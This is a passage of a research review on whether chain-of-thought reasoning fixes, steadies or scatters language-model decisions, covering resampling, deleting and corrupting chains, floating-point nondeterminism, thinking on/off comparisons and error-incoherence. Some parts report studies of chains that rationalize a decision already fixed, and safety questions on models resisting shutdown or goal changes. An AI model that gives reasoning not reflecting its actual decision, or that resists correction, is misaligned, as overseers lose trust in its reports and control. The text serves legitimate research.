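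The other limit is that continuation variance measures only the disagreement among continuations of the same partial chain. It leaves out how much q varies between partial chains, much as rerunning one prompt leaves out the variance between contexts. Suppose four of a prompt's eight partial chains always lead to refusal and the other four always lead to compliance. The continuation variance is 0, yet two fresh runs of the prompt would agree only half the time, because chance early in the chain fixes the decision. The continuation variance would also be 0 if all eight always led to refusal, but then the prompt may have fixed the decision before the chain began.

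### Did the reasoning produce the decision?

A decision that is fixed after the first 20% of a chain of thought could still result from reasoning, since that part of a long chain may contain the whole argument. To show that the chain is rationalization, meaning a justification for a choice already made, researchers need evidence that the decision was fixed before the chain began or that changing the chain's contents doesn't change the decision.

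Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of the chain of thought to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. On prompts held out from training, its accuracy was 76–88%, with refusals and compliance weighted equally. A classifier that saw only the token did little better than chance. The signal in the internal state rose sharply as the model finished reading the prompt.

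Most of the decision was therefore predictable from the prompt. A comparison with reasoning switched off supports this, since 70–97% of prompts had the same majority label over 32 runs with thinking as over 32 runs without it. But the classifier learned from only one run of each prompt, so it mainly shows which prompts a model tends to refuse, not why two runs of the same prompt might differ. A predictable outcome also doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect, because it's predictable that a competent student will get a sum right even though the student has to work it out.

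Deleting parts of the chain tests more directly how much the answer depends on it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. When the task was to classify a review as positive or negative, a deletion changed GPT-5.4's answer only 0.1% of the time. On GSM8K math problems, a deletion changed DeepSeek-R1-32B's answer 91% of the time.

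An answer can depend on the chain of thought as a whole even when removing any one sentence would not change it. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K was 55 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than without it, but removing one sentence changed its answer less than 4% of the time. The remaining sentences may contain enough of the same information to reach the same answer. The model may also write the removed idea again later in the chain, as *Thought Branches* (2025) reports reasoning models often do, so a single edit can understate how much the idea matters.

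Some high scores should also be treated with caution. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its sentiment answer after 88% of deletions, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign of genuine reasoning. But when they gave o4-mini one of its sentences alone, it returned the original answer only 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between two labels would match the original about half the time, so o4-mini may often have failed to give a usable answer to the shortened text.

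### Putting errors into a chain

One false statement in a chain of thought usually doesn't spoil a current reasoning model's answer, so early text doesn't always reinforce itself. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 competition math problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They cut each model's own correct chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and altered it in one of seven ways. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of reasoning about another topic. They then had the model continue the altered chain eight times and counted the model as robust if at least five continuations reached the correct answer.

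Most models recovered from nearly every alteration. When the chain of thought was cut at 30%, QwQ-32B succeeded 99.3% of the time, an 8-billion-parameter model 94.0% and a 1.5-billion-parameter model 65.3%. Early alterations did more harm than late ones. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

When models were swapped partway through a chain of thought, recovery depended mostly on which model continued it. QwQ-32B succeeded 97.1% of the time when it continued an altered chain from the smallest model, compared with 67.1% when the smallest model continued one from QwQ-32B.

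Expressing doubt seems to be part of how the models recover. About 15% of sentences in unaltered chains expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after an alteration helped most when the inserted text was the start of unrelated reasoning. In that case, it raised the success rate by 20.5 percentage points on logic problems cut at 10%. The gain was small with most other alterations.

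Paraphrasing the chain had the opposite effect. An accurate paraphrase by another model removed many expressions of doubt, and the original model continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Although paraphrasing changed the tone and not the content, it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, including adding false facts. Paraphrasing early in the chain also shortened most models' reasoning by about 60%.

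This study used only problems that all the models had already solved, so it provides little evidence about questions near the limit of a model's ability. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) found that errors do much more damage on such questions. Jia and Mu inserted one false step into correct chains from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model without reasoning training, and had the model continue from that point. They did not ask for the answer in a separate message, because the model could then have solved the question again from the start.

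| Benchmark | Accuracy without inserted errors | Inserted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The type of error explains little of the difference between tasks. False numbers rarely changed the answer on GSM8K, but they changed it 64.5% of the time on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. Verbal errors on GSM8K changed the answer only 6.5% of the time. Some continuations on a hard task would fail even without an inserted error, so the errors did not cause every wrong answer. But the failed continuations reused more words from the false step than the continuations that ignored it did, which suggests the model was often following it.

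Gemma mostly ignored the false step without comment on easy questions, so its chain had little influence on the answer. The chain mattered on hard questions, where an error in it was more likely to affect the answer. Jia and Mu found that errors propagated much less in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has reasoning training. Path dependence should therefore be strongest when a question is hard for the model and the model checks its work poorly.

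The effect of an early error also depends on model size. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models GSM8K problems with partial solutions that the models had not written. An arithmetic error in the partial solution lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points for Ministral 3B and 56 for Gemma 3 4B, but did not lower it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

### Differences as small as a rounding error

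Rounding errors are a far smaller disturbance than an inserted false step, and they have nothing to do with the question. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. The order depends on how the software divides the work among graphics processors (GPUs). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that it can also depend on which other users' requests the system processes at the same time. Deterministic modes exist, but they slow the system down.

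In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how far these differences spread by running four models at temperature 0 on 12 hardware setups. The setups differed in the type and number of GPUs and in how many prompts the system processed together. In one example, a model was choosing between "know" and "have" as the next word. On one setup, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Because a model at temperature 0 picks the most probable word, this small change produced a different word, and the model then generated every later token from a different text.

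DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote diverging texts for over 90% of the 500 math problems in MATH500 when it ran in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors, the texts diverged for only 2.2% of the problems. Each problem's prompt and the model's weights stayed the same, and the software did no random sampling, so neither wording nor sampling could have caused the difference.

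Diverging text didn't always lead to a different answer. On MATH500, this model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points across the setups, although individual answers can change in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. On the harder AIME 2024, the standard deviation was 9.15 points. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, but a 9-point swing still means several answers changed between right and wrong.

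Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME. The reasoning models often had nearly tied top tokens, and they could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others. Yuan and colleagues compared different models with different limits, so their data don't show whether reasoning training, chain length or the difficulty of the problems for each model caused the larger variation in the reasoning models' scores.

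### Telling a magnified difference from a prompt effect

The rounding experiment isolates path dependence because every run starts from the same prompt. When two prompts with different wording or framing lead to different decisions, the model may have favored different options before any reasoning, or the chains of thought may have enlarged a small initial difference.

Resampling with full continuations can't separate these causes by itself. For a given prompt, the probability of option X, averaged over all the partial chains the model might write, equals the overall probability p(X | x) at every cutting point. The average gap between two frames is therefore the same wherever the experimenter cuts the chain.

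To measure what the reasoning adds, an experimenter also needs to compare the model's answers without reasoning to its answers after a full chain. Suppose a model picks X 55% of the time under frame A and 45% under frame B without reasoning, but 95% and 20% after reasoning. The chains have magnified the difference from 10 points to 75. If the answers without reasoning were already at 95% and 20%, the difference came from the prompt and the chains preserved it. If the gap is smaller after reasoning, the chains have corrected some of it. Immediate answers are an imperfect baseline for a reasoning model, since it may perform oddly without reasoning.

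An experimenter could test whether the early text itself causes the difference by transplanting it between prompts. They would take the first fifth of many chains written under frame A, place each one after the prompt for frame B, and let the model continue, then do the same in the other direction. If the final decisions match the frame the transplanted text came from, the early text determined them, but if they match the frame in the new prompt, the model is still responding to the prompt.

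## Does switching reasoning on make repeated decisions agree?

A reasoning model and an ordinary model usually also differ in size, training data, post-training and tokenizer. If the reasoning model's repeated decisions agree more often, any of these differences could be the cause, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of chain of thought.

Some recent models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, depending on a setting in the request. A same-weights comparison asks one such model the same questions in both modes. The model's parameters stay the same, so any difference between the two sets of answers must come from the setting or from chance.

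Comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off only works if the setting takes effect. Bahuguna, who showed that majority voting can backfire on hard science questions, tried this comparison on a commercial service that accepted the setting but ignored it. Althoubi avoided this problem by running two sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 model.

### Do wrong answers coincide more often?

Althoubi gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. MATH500, AIME and AMC (a US mathematics competition) require the model to work out a number, while GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, with four and ten options respectively. Each model answered every problem eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, using the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6.

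The main measurement was the collision index, the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n of the eight answers are wrong, and n_a of those give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the wrong answers a

Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those six are 12, one is 15 and one is 20. Only the four 12s can form matching pairs, so C = (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. If 12, 15 and 20 each appeared twice instead, C would be 0.2. C is 1 when all the wrong answers are the same and 0 when they all differ. A problem needs at least two wrong answers to be counted.

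| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The average index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If the reasoning setting had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten rising would be about 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they come from only two sets of weights. Althoubi treats this p-value as secondary to the pattern.

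The two modes also got different problems wrong. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off but to only 25 with it on, and those 25 may be harder or more likely to produce one particular mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems, by a median of 0.124. The tenth, AMC at 32B, had only seven, which was below a minimum set in advance.

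Most of the matched comparisons are too small to be convincing alone. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero in only three of the nine, all on multiple-choice benchmarks. The paper's text gives the count as four, but only three of the intervals it lists exclude zero. The evidence for an effect comes from the consistent direction of the differences, and the size of the effect remains uncertain.

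Althoubi also found that Qwen3-8B gave 522 different answers on MATH500 with reasoning off and 339 with it on. This is weaker evidence, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes and so tends to produce fewer different answers even if its mistakes are just as scattered.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the model chose every available option in both modes, but its wrong answers were concentrated on fewer options when it reasoned. Althoubi argues that a preference for certain letters can't explain this, since the weights and the prompt were the same in both modes. That rules out a fixed preference, but reasoning could strengthen a preference for certain letters. Shuffling the options, as Ding did with GPT-4.1, would test this.

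The study also shows that comparing model families can be misleading. On GPQA Diamond, Google's Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training, had a collision index of 0.722, while the reasoning models Olmo-3-Think-7B and Olmo-3-Think-32B had 0.662 and 0.718. Someone who compared only these models would have concluded that reasoning scatters errors.

### Why voting still helped

When errors coincide, majority voting should work less well. At first, the results on MATH500 seem to bear this out. Voting over eight runs raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four models without reasoning or with it switched off. But the reasoning models were already right about 95 or 96% of the time, so they had less room to improve. Althoubi corrected for this by dividing each gain by the available headroom:

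share of headroom gained = (accuracy of vote − accuracy of one run) / (1 − accuracy of one run)

The average share was 0.250 with reasoning and 0.249 without it. These averages mix Qwen3 with Olmo and Gemma, so they don't compare identical weights with and without reasoning, but the Qwen3 pairs are also close. At 8B, the share was 0.308 with reasoning on and 0.321 with it off. At 32B, it was 0.286 with reasoning on and 0.301 with it off.

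Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning makes errors coincide, which hurts voting on problems where correct answers are in the minority, but also leaves fewer such problems. Averaged over the ten same-weights comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were correct fell from 0.369 to 0.136. The fall was largest on the competition problems and smallest on GPQA Diamond, where the share for Qwen3-8B fell only from 0.470 to 0.339.

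A rough calculation shows why coincident errors did so little harm on MATH500. With reasoning off, voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points. On 11.4% of the problems, fewer than half the runs were correct. Across all five benchmarks, when correct answers were in the minority but not absent, voting produced the right answer 13% of the time. If that rate holds on MATH500, these problems account for at most 1.5 points of the gain. The rest came from problems that the model usually got right, where voting removes occasional mistakes whether or not they coincide.

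The rescue rate fell when reasoning was on, from 13.0% to 6.7% for the 8B model and from 20.1% to 14.9% for the 32B model. Both changes fit the theory, but Althoubi doesn't treat them as confirmation because too few problems qualified.

Agreement also became a slightly worse guide to correctness with reasoning on. On the four benchmarks other than MATH500, the chance that a correct answer from Qwen3-8B had higher agreement than an incorrect one was 0.869 with reasoning off and 0.805 with it on. Qwen3-32B showed nearly the same drop, although the pattern didn't hold on every individual benchmark.

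### From coinciding errors to overall agreement

The collision index leaves out correct answers, so it isn't the same as within-context agreement. If a run is right with probability r and two wrong runs coincide with probability C, then two runs of one prompt agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)² · C

A higher C can only increase agreement, but a higher r can reduce it. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so its runs always agree. If reasoning corrects the answer in half the runs and leaves the old error in the rest, agreement drops to 0.5 even though the model is more accurate.

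Something like this may explain why other comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning don't show a clear gain. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 short brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Extended thinking raised Claude's accuracy from 77.3% to 80.3%, and the share of questions it got right in every run from 71% to 74%. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.0%, but the share it got right in every run rose only from 63% to 64%.

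Tang describes ten runs per question but reports 300 answers to 100 questions, which implies three runs. If there were three, a question that a model answered correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others contributes one or two correct answers, so the totals limit how many such questions there were. Claude must have had between 10 and 19 in each mode, and GPT-5.4 between 12 and 23 without thinking and between 15 and 30 with it. Thinking produced more correct answers, but there is no sign that it reduced the number of questions with mixed results.

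*Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) reports that two models gave less consistent answers with thinking on. Each model answered closed-ended questions about medical images three times, at a temperature of 0.8. Consistency fell by 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. The second change is negligible, but the first shows that reasoning does not always make repeated answers converge.

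### What the "off" setting leaves on

In Althoubi's experiment, Qwen3 still wrote at length before answering when reasoning was off. The 8B model averaged 1,674 tokens per problem in this mode, compared with 7,066 with reasoning on. On AIME, it averaged about 5,000 even with reasoning off. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with shorter worked solutions, and doesn't show what happens when a model answers immediately.

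Other researchers have found that models can still reason when reasoning is switched off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) took answers that Qwen3 models gave with reasoning off and searched them for words typical of reflection. Another model checked the answers containing such words and found implicit reasoning in 92–100% of them. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models and found that the off setting removed reasoning mainly on true-or-false questions, less well on multiple-choice questions, and hardly at all on open-ended ones. Comparing answers with reasoning on and off therefore isolates the effect of reasoning best for simple yes/no decisions and worst for mathematics, where most of the evidence comes from.

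The results may differ partly because switching reasoning on adds more random sampling in some studies than in others. When a model answers a closed question immediately, chance affects only the choice of answer. A chain of thought adds hundreds of random draws that could lead to a different answer. But if the model writes out a worked solution even with reasoning off, it makes those draws in both modes. None of these studies tested this explanation.

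Even if the switch worked perfectly, comparing the two modes would measure only the effect of writing out a chain of thought. Qwen3's developers trained the same weights for both modes, so Qwen3 with reasoning off isn't equivalent to a model that never had reasoning training.

### Moral verdicts with thinking on and off

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared the same model weights with thinking on and off, using decisions that have no answer key. Five models judged 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and pandemic triage. Each model gave three binary verdicts per scenario in each mode. The prompt required the verdict before the reasons, so with thinking off, a model had to choose before it wrote any argument.

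Ten of the scenarios had two wordings, and ten others had three versions that differed only in a person's demographic details, such as nationality, race or age.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens, thinking on | Verdicts that changed between modes | Paraphrase pairs with matching verdicts (of 10), off → on | Demographic sets with differing verdicts (of 10), off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
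| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 |

Thinking rarely changed the majority verdict, and some of the changes may be due to chance. Even within a single mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. There was also little room for thinking to change the verdict on most scenarios. With thinking off, all five models reached the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios, and Madur notes that many of the 100 are textbook cases the models have almost certainly seen in training.

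Three runs are too few to detect moderate variation. A model that chooses one verdict with probability 0.9 will give the same verdict in all three runs 73% of the time. Three of the five models also ran at temperature 0, which suppresses most variation between runs. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that thinking seldom reverses a verdict than that it makes verdicts more repeatable.

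Madur calls thinking mode a "defensible default" where fairness matters, because it reduced demographic inconsistency in three models and increased it in none. The reductions total only four demographic sets. On the paraphrase test, the only changes were increases in inconsistency, of one pair each for Claude and DeepSeek. Neither test is large enough to show whether thinking makes a model less sensitive to irrelevant details.

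The amount of thinking also varied about eightyfold between models. Claude averaged only 33 reasoning tokens, perhaps two sentences, so its stable verdicts are weak evidence of what extended reasoning would do. Gemini 3 Flash had no true "off" setting, and Madur compared minimal thinking with low thinking.

The models also chose an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, to describe each judgment. For every model, this label changed between modes more often than the verdict did, on 9–19% of scenarios. Madur infers that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the decision. But the labels also differed between runs within one mode, on 4–22 scenarios, so part of that gap is probably noise.

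Ri and colleagues found a similar result for refusals, using far more prompts. Most prompts kept the same majority decision when thinking was switched on, and the decisions that changed didn't make the models better overall at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Thinking mostly moved the threshold for refusing. It tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning too willing to comply, and it had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

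### A narrower spread after one chain

Some of the clearest evidence that reasoning narrows the range of decisions a model might make comes from judge models, which rate or compare other language models' outputs. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined the probability a judge model assigned to every possible rating, not only the rating it gave. They compared these probabilities with and without a prompt that asked the judge to explain briefly first.

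When GPT-4o rated single responses from 1 to 9 on the RewardBench benchmark, the standard deviation of its ratings was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. Explanations reduced the spread in all 12 combinations of two models, two benchmarks and three ways of asking for a judgment.

Wang, Zhang and Choi used greedy decoding to generate one explanation per judgment, then measured the spread of ratings that could follow it. Like the continuation variance in the refusal experiments, this spread doesn't include differences between chains. Two separate runs could still end in different ratings, so the result doesn't show that separate runs would agree more.

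Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the narrowing to the model committing to one line of reasoning. Under that explanation, different runs could still commit to different lines.

The wider spread also contained useful information. A judge's average rating identified the better of two responses more accurately without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Explanations also made it more common for judges to show severe position bias, where their preference depends heavily on which response comes first. This weakens Althoubi's argument that position can't account for the concentration of multiple-choice errors, because reasoning can change how much position matters.

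Studies of the stability of judges' verdicts give mixed results. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), thinking judges averaged about 91% consistency across a series of bias tests, compared with about 85% for non-thinking judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation made weaker judges less stable on hard comparisons, with a 52% deterioration for Qwen3-30B, while a few stronger judges such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved slightly.

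### Questions without a right answer

Better reasoning can make a model's repeated decisions agree by making them more accurate. This can't happen when the model chooses between two equally qualified applicants, because there is no correct answer. In that case, whether reasoning makes the decisions agree depends on whether it strengthens a preference the model already has.

The best reason to expect some carryover to evenly balanced decisions is that Althoubi measured wrong answers. They coincided more often with reasoning on, and correctness can't explain that. But wrong answers to a technical question may coincide because of a common mistake or a plausible option, which an evenly balanced decision lacks.

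The collision index can't show whether reasoning makes repeated decisions agree. Any two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same, so the index is always 1, and in an open decision no answer counts as wrong. An experimenter would need to estimate the probability of each option with and without reasoning. Suppose a model choosing between two applicants picks the first in 60% of its immediate answers, so that two runs agree 52% of the time. Reasoning might raise that probability to 95% and agreement to about 90%, or it might change neither. Each run could end with a confident recommendation in either case. With 50 runs per mode, the standard error of each estimated probability is at most about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

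Reasoning doesn't always make a model treat a contested question as though it had one answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested how well models could predict how much people would disagree when labeling the same text. It compared methods in 50 settings, which combined five model sizes, five datasets and two ways of prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting improved the predictions of models trained with RLHF, though predicting other people's disagreement is a different task from making a decision.

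## Does longer reasoning steady decisions or scatter them?

A model may write 500 tokens of reasoning on one question and 20,000 on another, or twice as much on its second attempt at a question as on its first. A developer can also request more reasoning by raising the model's reasoning budget, and an experimenter can use software to keep the model going after it tries to stop. Answers vary more when the model chooses to reason for longer or is kept from stopping, but they vary slightly less when a developer raises the budget.

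Most of the evidence about naturally longer reasoning comes from Hägele and colleagues. They asked whether AI systems fail the same way every time, which would suggest they are pursuing a wrong goal, or differently each time, which would look more like an industrial accident.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is a steady lean away from the right answer, and variance, which is the scatter of individual answers around their average:

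error = bias² + variance

To get error-incoherence, the share that comes from variance, researchers total both quantities over a set of questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes in every run, and close to 1 if nearly all of its error comes from differences between runs.

For a multiple-choice question, we can write each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Suppose a model answers a four-option question 30 times and picks A, the correct option, 15 times, B 9 times and C 6 times. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). The squared bias is the squared distance from this average to the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.38. The variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to their average, which is 0.62. The total error is 1.00, so error-incoherence, the variance's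 share of the total, is 62%. If all 15 wrong answers had been B, error-incoherence would have been 50%.

With answers written this way, the variance equals the probability that two independent runs disagree. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it can rise while a model's decisions become more repeatable. Suppose a model's average error over a set of questions is 0.4, of which 0.1 is variance. Its error-incoherence is 25%. A better model has an error of 0.1, of which 0.07 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 70%. The better model's answers vary less, but its squared bias is only a tenth as large (0.03 compared with 0.3), so variance makes up a larger share of its error.

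Accuracy also affects the ratio directly. If r is the probability that a run is right and C is the collision index, error-incoherence on a single question is

[(1 + r) − (1 − r) · C] / 2

On a yes/no question, C is 1 and the formula reduces to r. A model that is right 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%, and a model that is right 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 10%, yet two runs of either model agree 82% of the time.

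For their main results, Hägele and colleagues use a version of the measure based on the logarithms of probabilities. They also asked the commercial models to give a probability for every option instead of picking one. The formula above therefore doesn't apply exactly to their figures, although they found similar patterns with squared distances and with single answers.

### Longer questions, longer runs and larger budgets

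The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, all reasoning models that were current in summer 2025. They answered questions from GPQA and MMLU, worked on the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and answered safety questions on topics such as self-preservation. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times, which was enough for stable averages over a benchmark but not necessarily for a reliable estimate on any single question.

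On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs consisted of three runs with each of ten different sets of worked examples. Only 30 of the 435 pairs of runs share the same prompt, so the variance on these two benchmarks is closer to a measure of disagreement across contexts than within one. On the programming tasks and safety questions, the runs differed only in their random draws.

Hägele and colleagues first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence was higher on the questions the model reasoned about longer. On GPQA, it rose with reasoning length at almost the same rate for every size of Qwen3, even though the larger versions were more accurate. On the programming tasks, where the researchers counted actions instead of tokens, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence overall but the steepest rise.

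For each GPQA question, they then split a model's runs into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. Splitting the programming runs by number of actions gave the same result.

Finally, they changed the amount of reasoning they requested. OpenAI's models had low, medium and high settings, and Claude had budgets of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between a model's long and short runs.

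The changes in error-incoherence probably reflect real changes in how much the answers varied. On questions that drew longer reasoning, both the error and the share of it due to variance rose, so the variance must have risen too. Both fell with larger reasoning budgets, so the variance must have fallen. Accuracy barely differed between long and short runs, so it is unlikely to explain the difference in error-incoherence there.

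An artificial experiment in the same study shows how errors can build up over a long sequence. The researchers trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each model then made 2,048 moves from each of 4,096 starting points. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps for every model. The models always took their most likely move, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from random sampling. Larger models got closer to the target on average, but their scatter shrank more slowly than their average error. This is a simple case of different starting points failing to converge, although tracing a path over a surface is very unlike weighing an argument.

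### Length or difficulty?

Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, so difficulty may explain why their answers to those questions varied more. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. A hard question can lead a model to the same misconception every time, and on a yes/no question, variance's share falls as accuracy falls. So the result doesn't follow just from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, which is the reason one commenter on the forum LessWrong gave for calling it trivial.

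Comparing long and short runs on the same question avoids this problem, because the question's difficulty is constant. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper*, a LessWrong post, explains that result differently: a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, whereas a long one can support almost any of them. The extra variation would then be a property of the questions and not evidence about the models. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about how models fail. It matters less for whether longer reasoning scatters decisions, because even on this account longer arguments lead to more varied answers.

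A more serious problem is that the model determines how long each run lasts. It stops once it reaches an answer, but keeps writing when two calculations disagree or an approach fails. Runs with these difficulties may also be more likely to end in an unusual answer. If so, the difficulties would cause both the length and the variation, and stopping the model earlier wouldn't necessarily make its answers more consistent.

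This could explain why longer runs vary more even though larger budgets reduce variation. Suppose half of a model's runs on a two-option question go smoothly and half run into trouble. With a small budget, 95% of the smooth runs and 60% of the troubled ones end in the model's usual answer. A larger budget lets the model check its work more in the troubled runs, and the figures rise to 97% and 70%. The troubled runs are longer and less consistent under both budgets, but the larger budget raises the probability that two randomly chosen runs agree from 65% to 72%.

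Of these three kinds of length, the experimenters controlled only the budget, so it gives the best evidence of what more reasoning does. That evidence is limited, because the companies haven't published how their settings work, and a higher setting may change more than the length. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct errors. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning. On GPQA, this frequency wasn't clearly related to error-incoherence. On MMLU, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the word was more frequent, which could mean that the model reconsidered its reasoning too often or that the questions were harder.

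### Safety questions and averaging

The safety questions came from a collection on topics such as whether a model would resist being shut down or accept changes to its goals. In the multiple-choice version, error-incoherence again tended to rise with reasoning length. But the results were noisy, and Hägele and colleagues show only the question sets with a noticeable trend. Their example of Sonnet 4 giving a different response in nearly every run is also not typical. They chose it because that question had one of the highest variances in the data.

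They then removed the options and let the models answer freely. An open answer has no single correct wording, so they could not measure bias. They used another model to convert each final answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far a model's 30 answers to a question lay from their average. With a few exceptions, the answers were more spread out on questions where the models reasoned longer. Differences in emphasis or detail can also increase this distance, so two answers that reach the same decision may still lie far apart.

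Averaging several runs reduces the scatter. The researchers drew 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of runs in each average, while the bias stayed the same. If one run has a variance of 0.32 and a squared bias of 0.20, an average of 32 runs has a variance of 0.01 and the same squared bias. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, then falls from 62% to 5%. Majority voting likewise keeps a model's most common answer even when it's wrong. Averaging is also hard to use with agents, because an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

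### What the critics dispute

The paper and an accompanying blog post received strong criticism on LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the researchers define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance but draw conclusions as if the word had its ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have very high error-incoherence, but that wouldn't make it safe. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Another commenter adds that variation can be deliberate, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to choose at random.

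RobertM also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. RobertM does not contest the results about length, and writes that the paper could honestly have reported those.

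One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologized for sloppy writing in the blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He considers error-incoherence to have a complex relation to model size and an extremely robust one to task length. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues likewise write that their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks.

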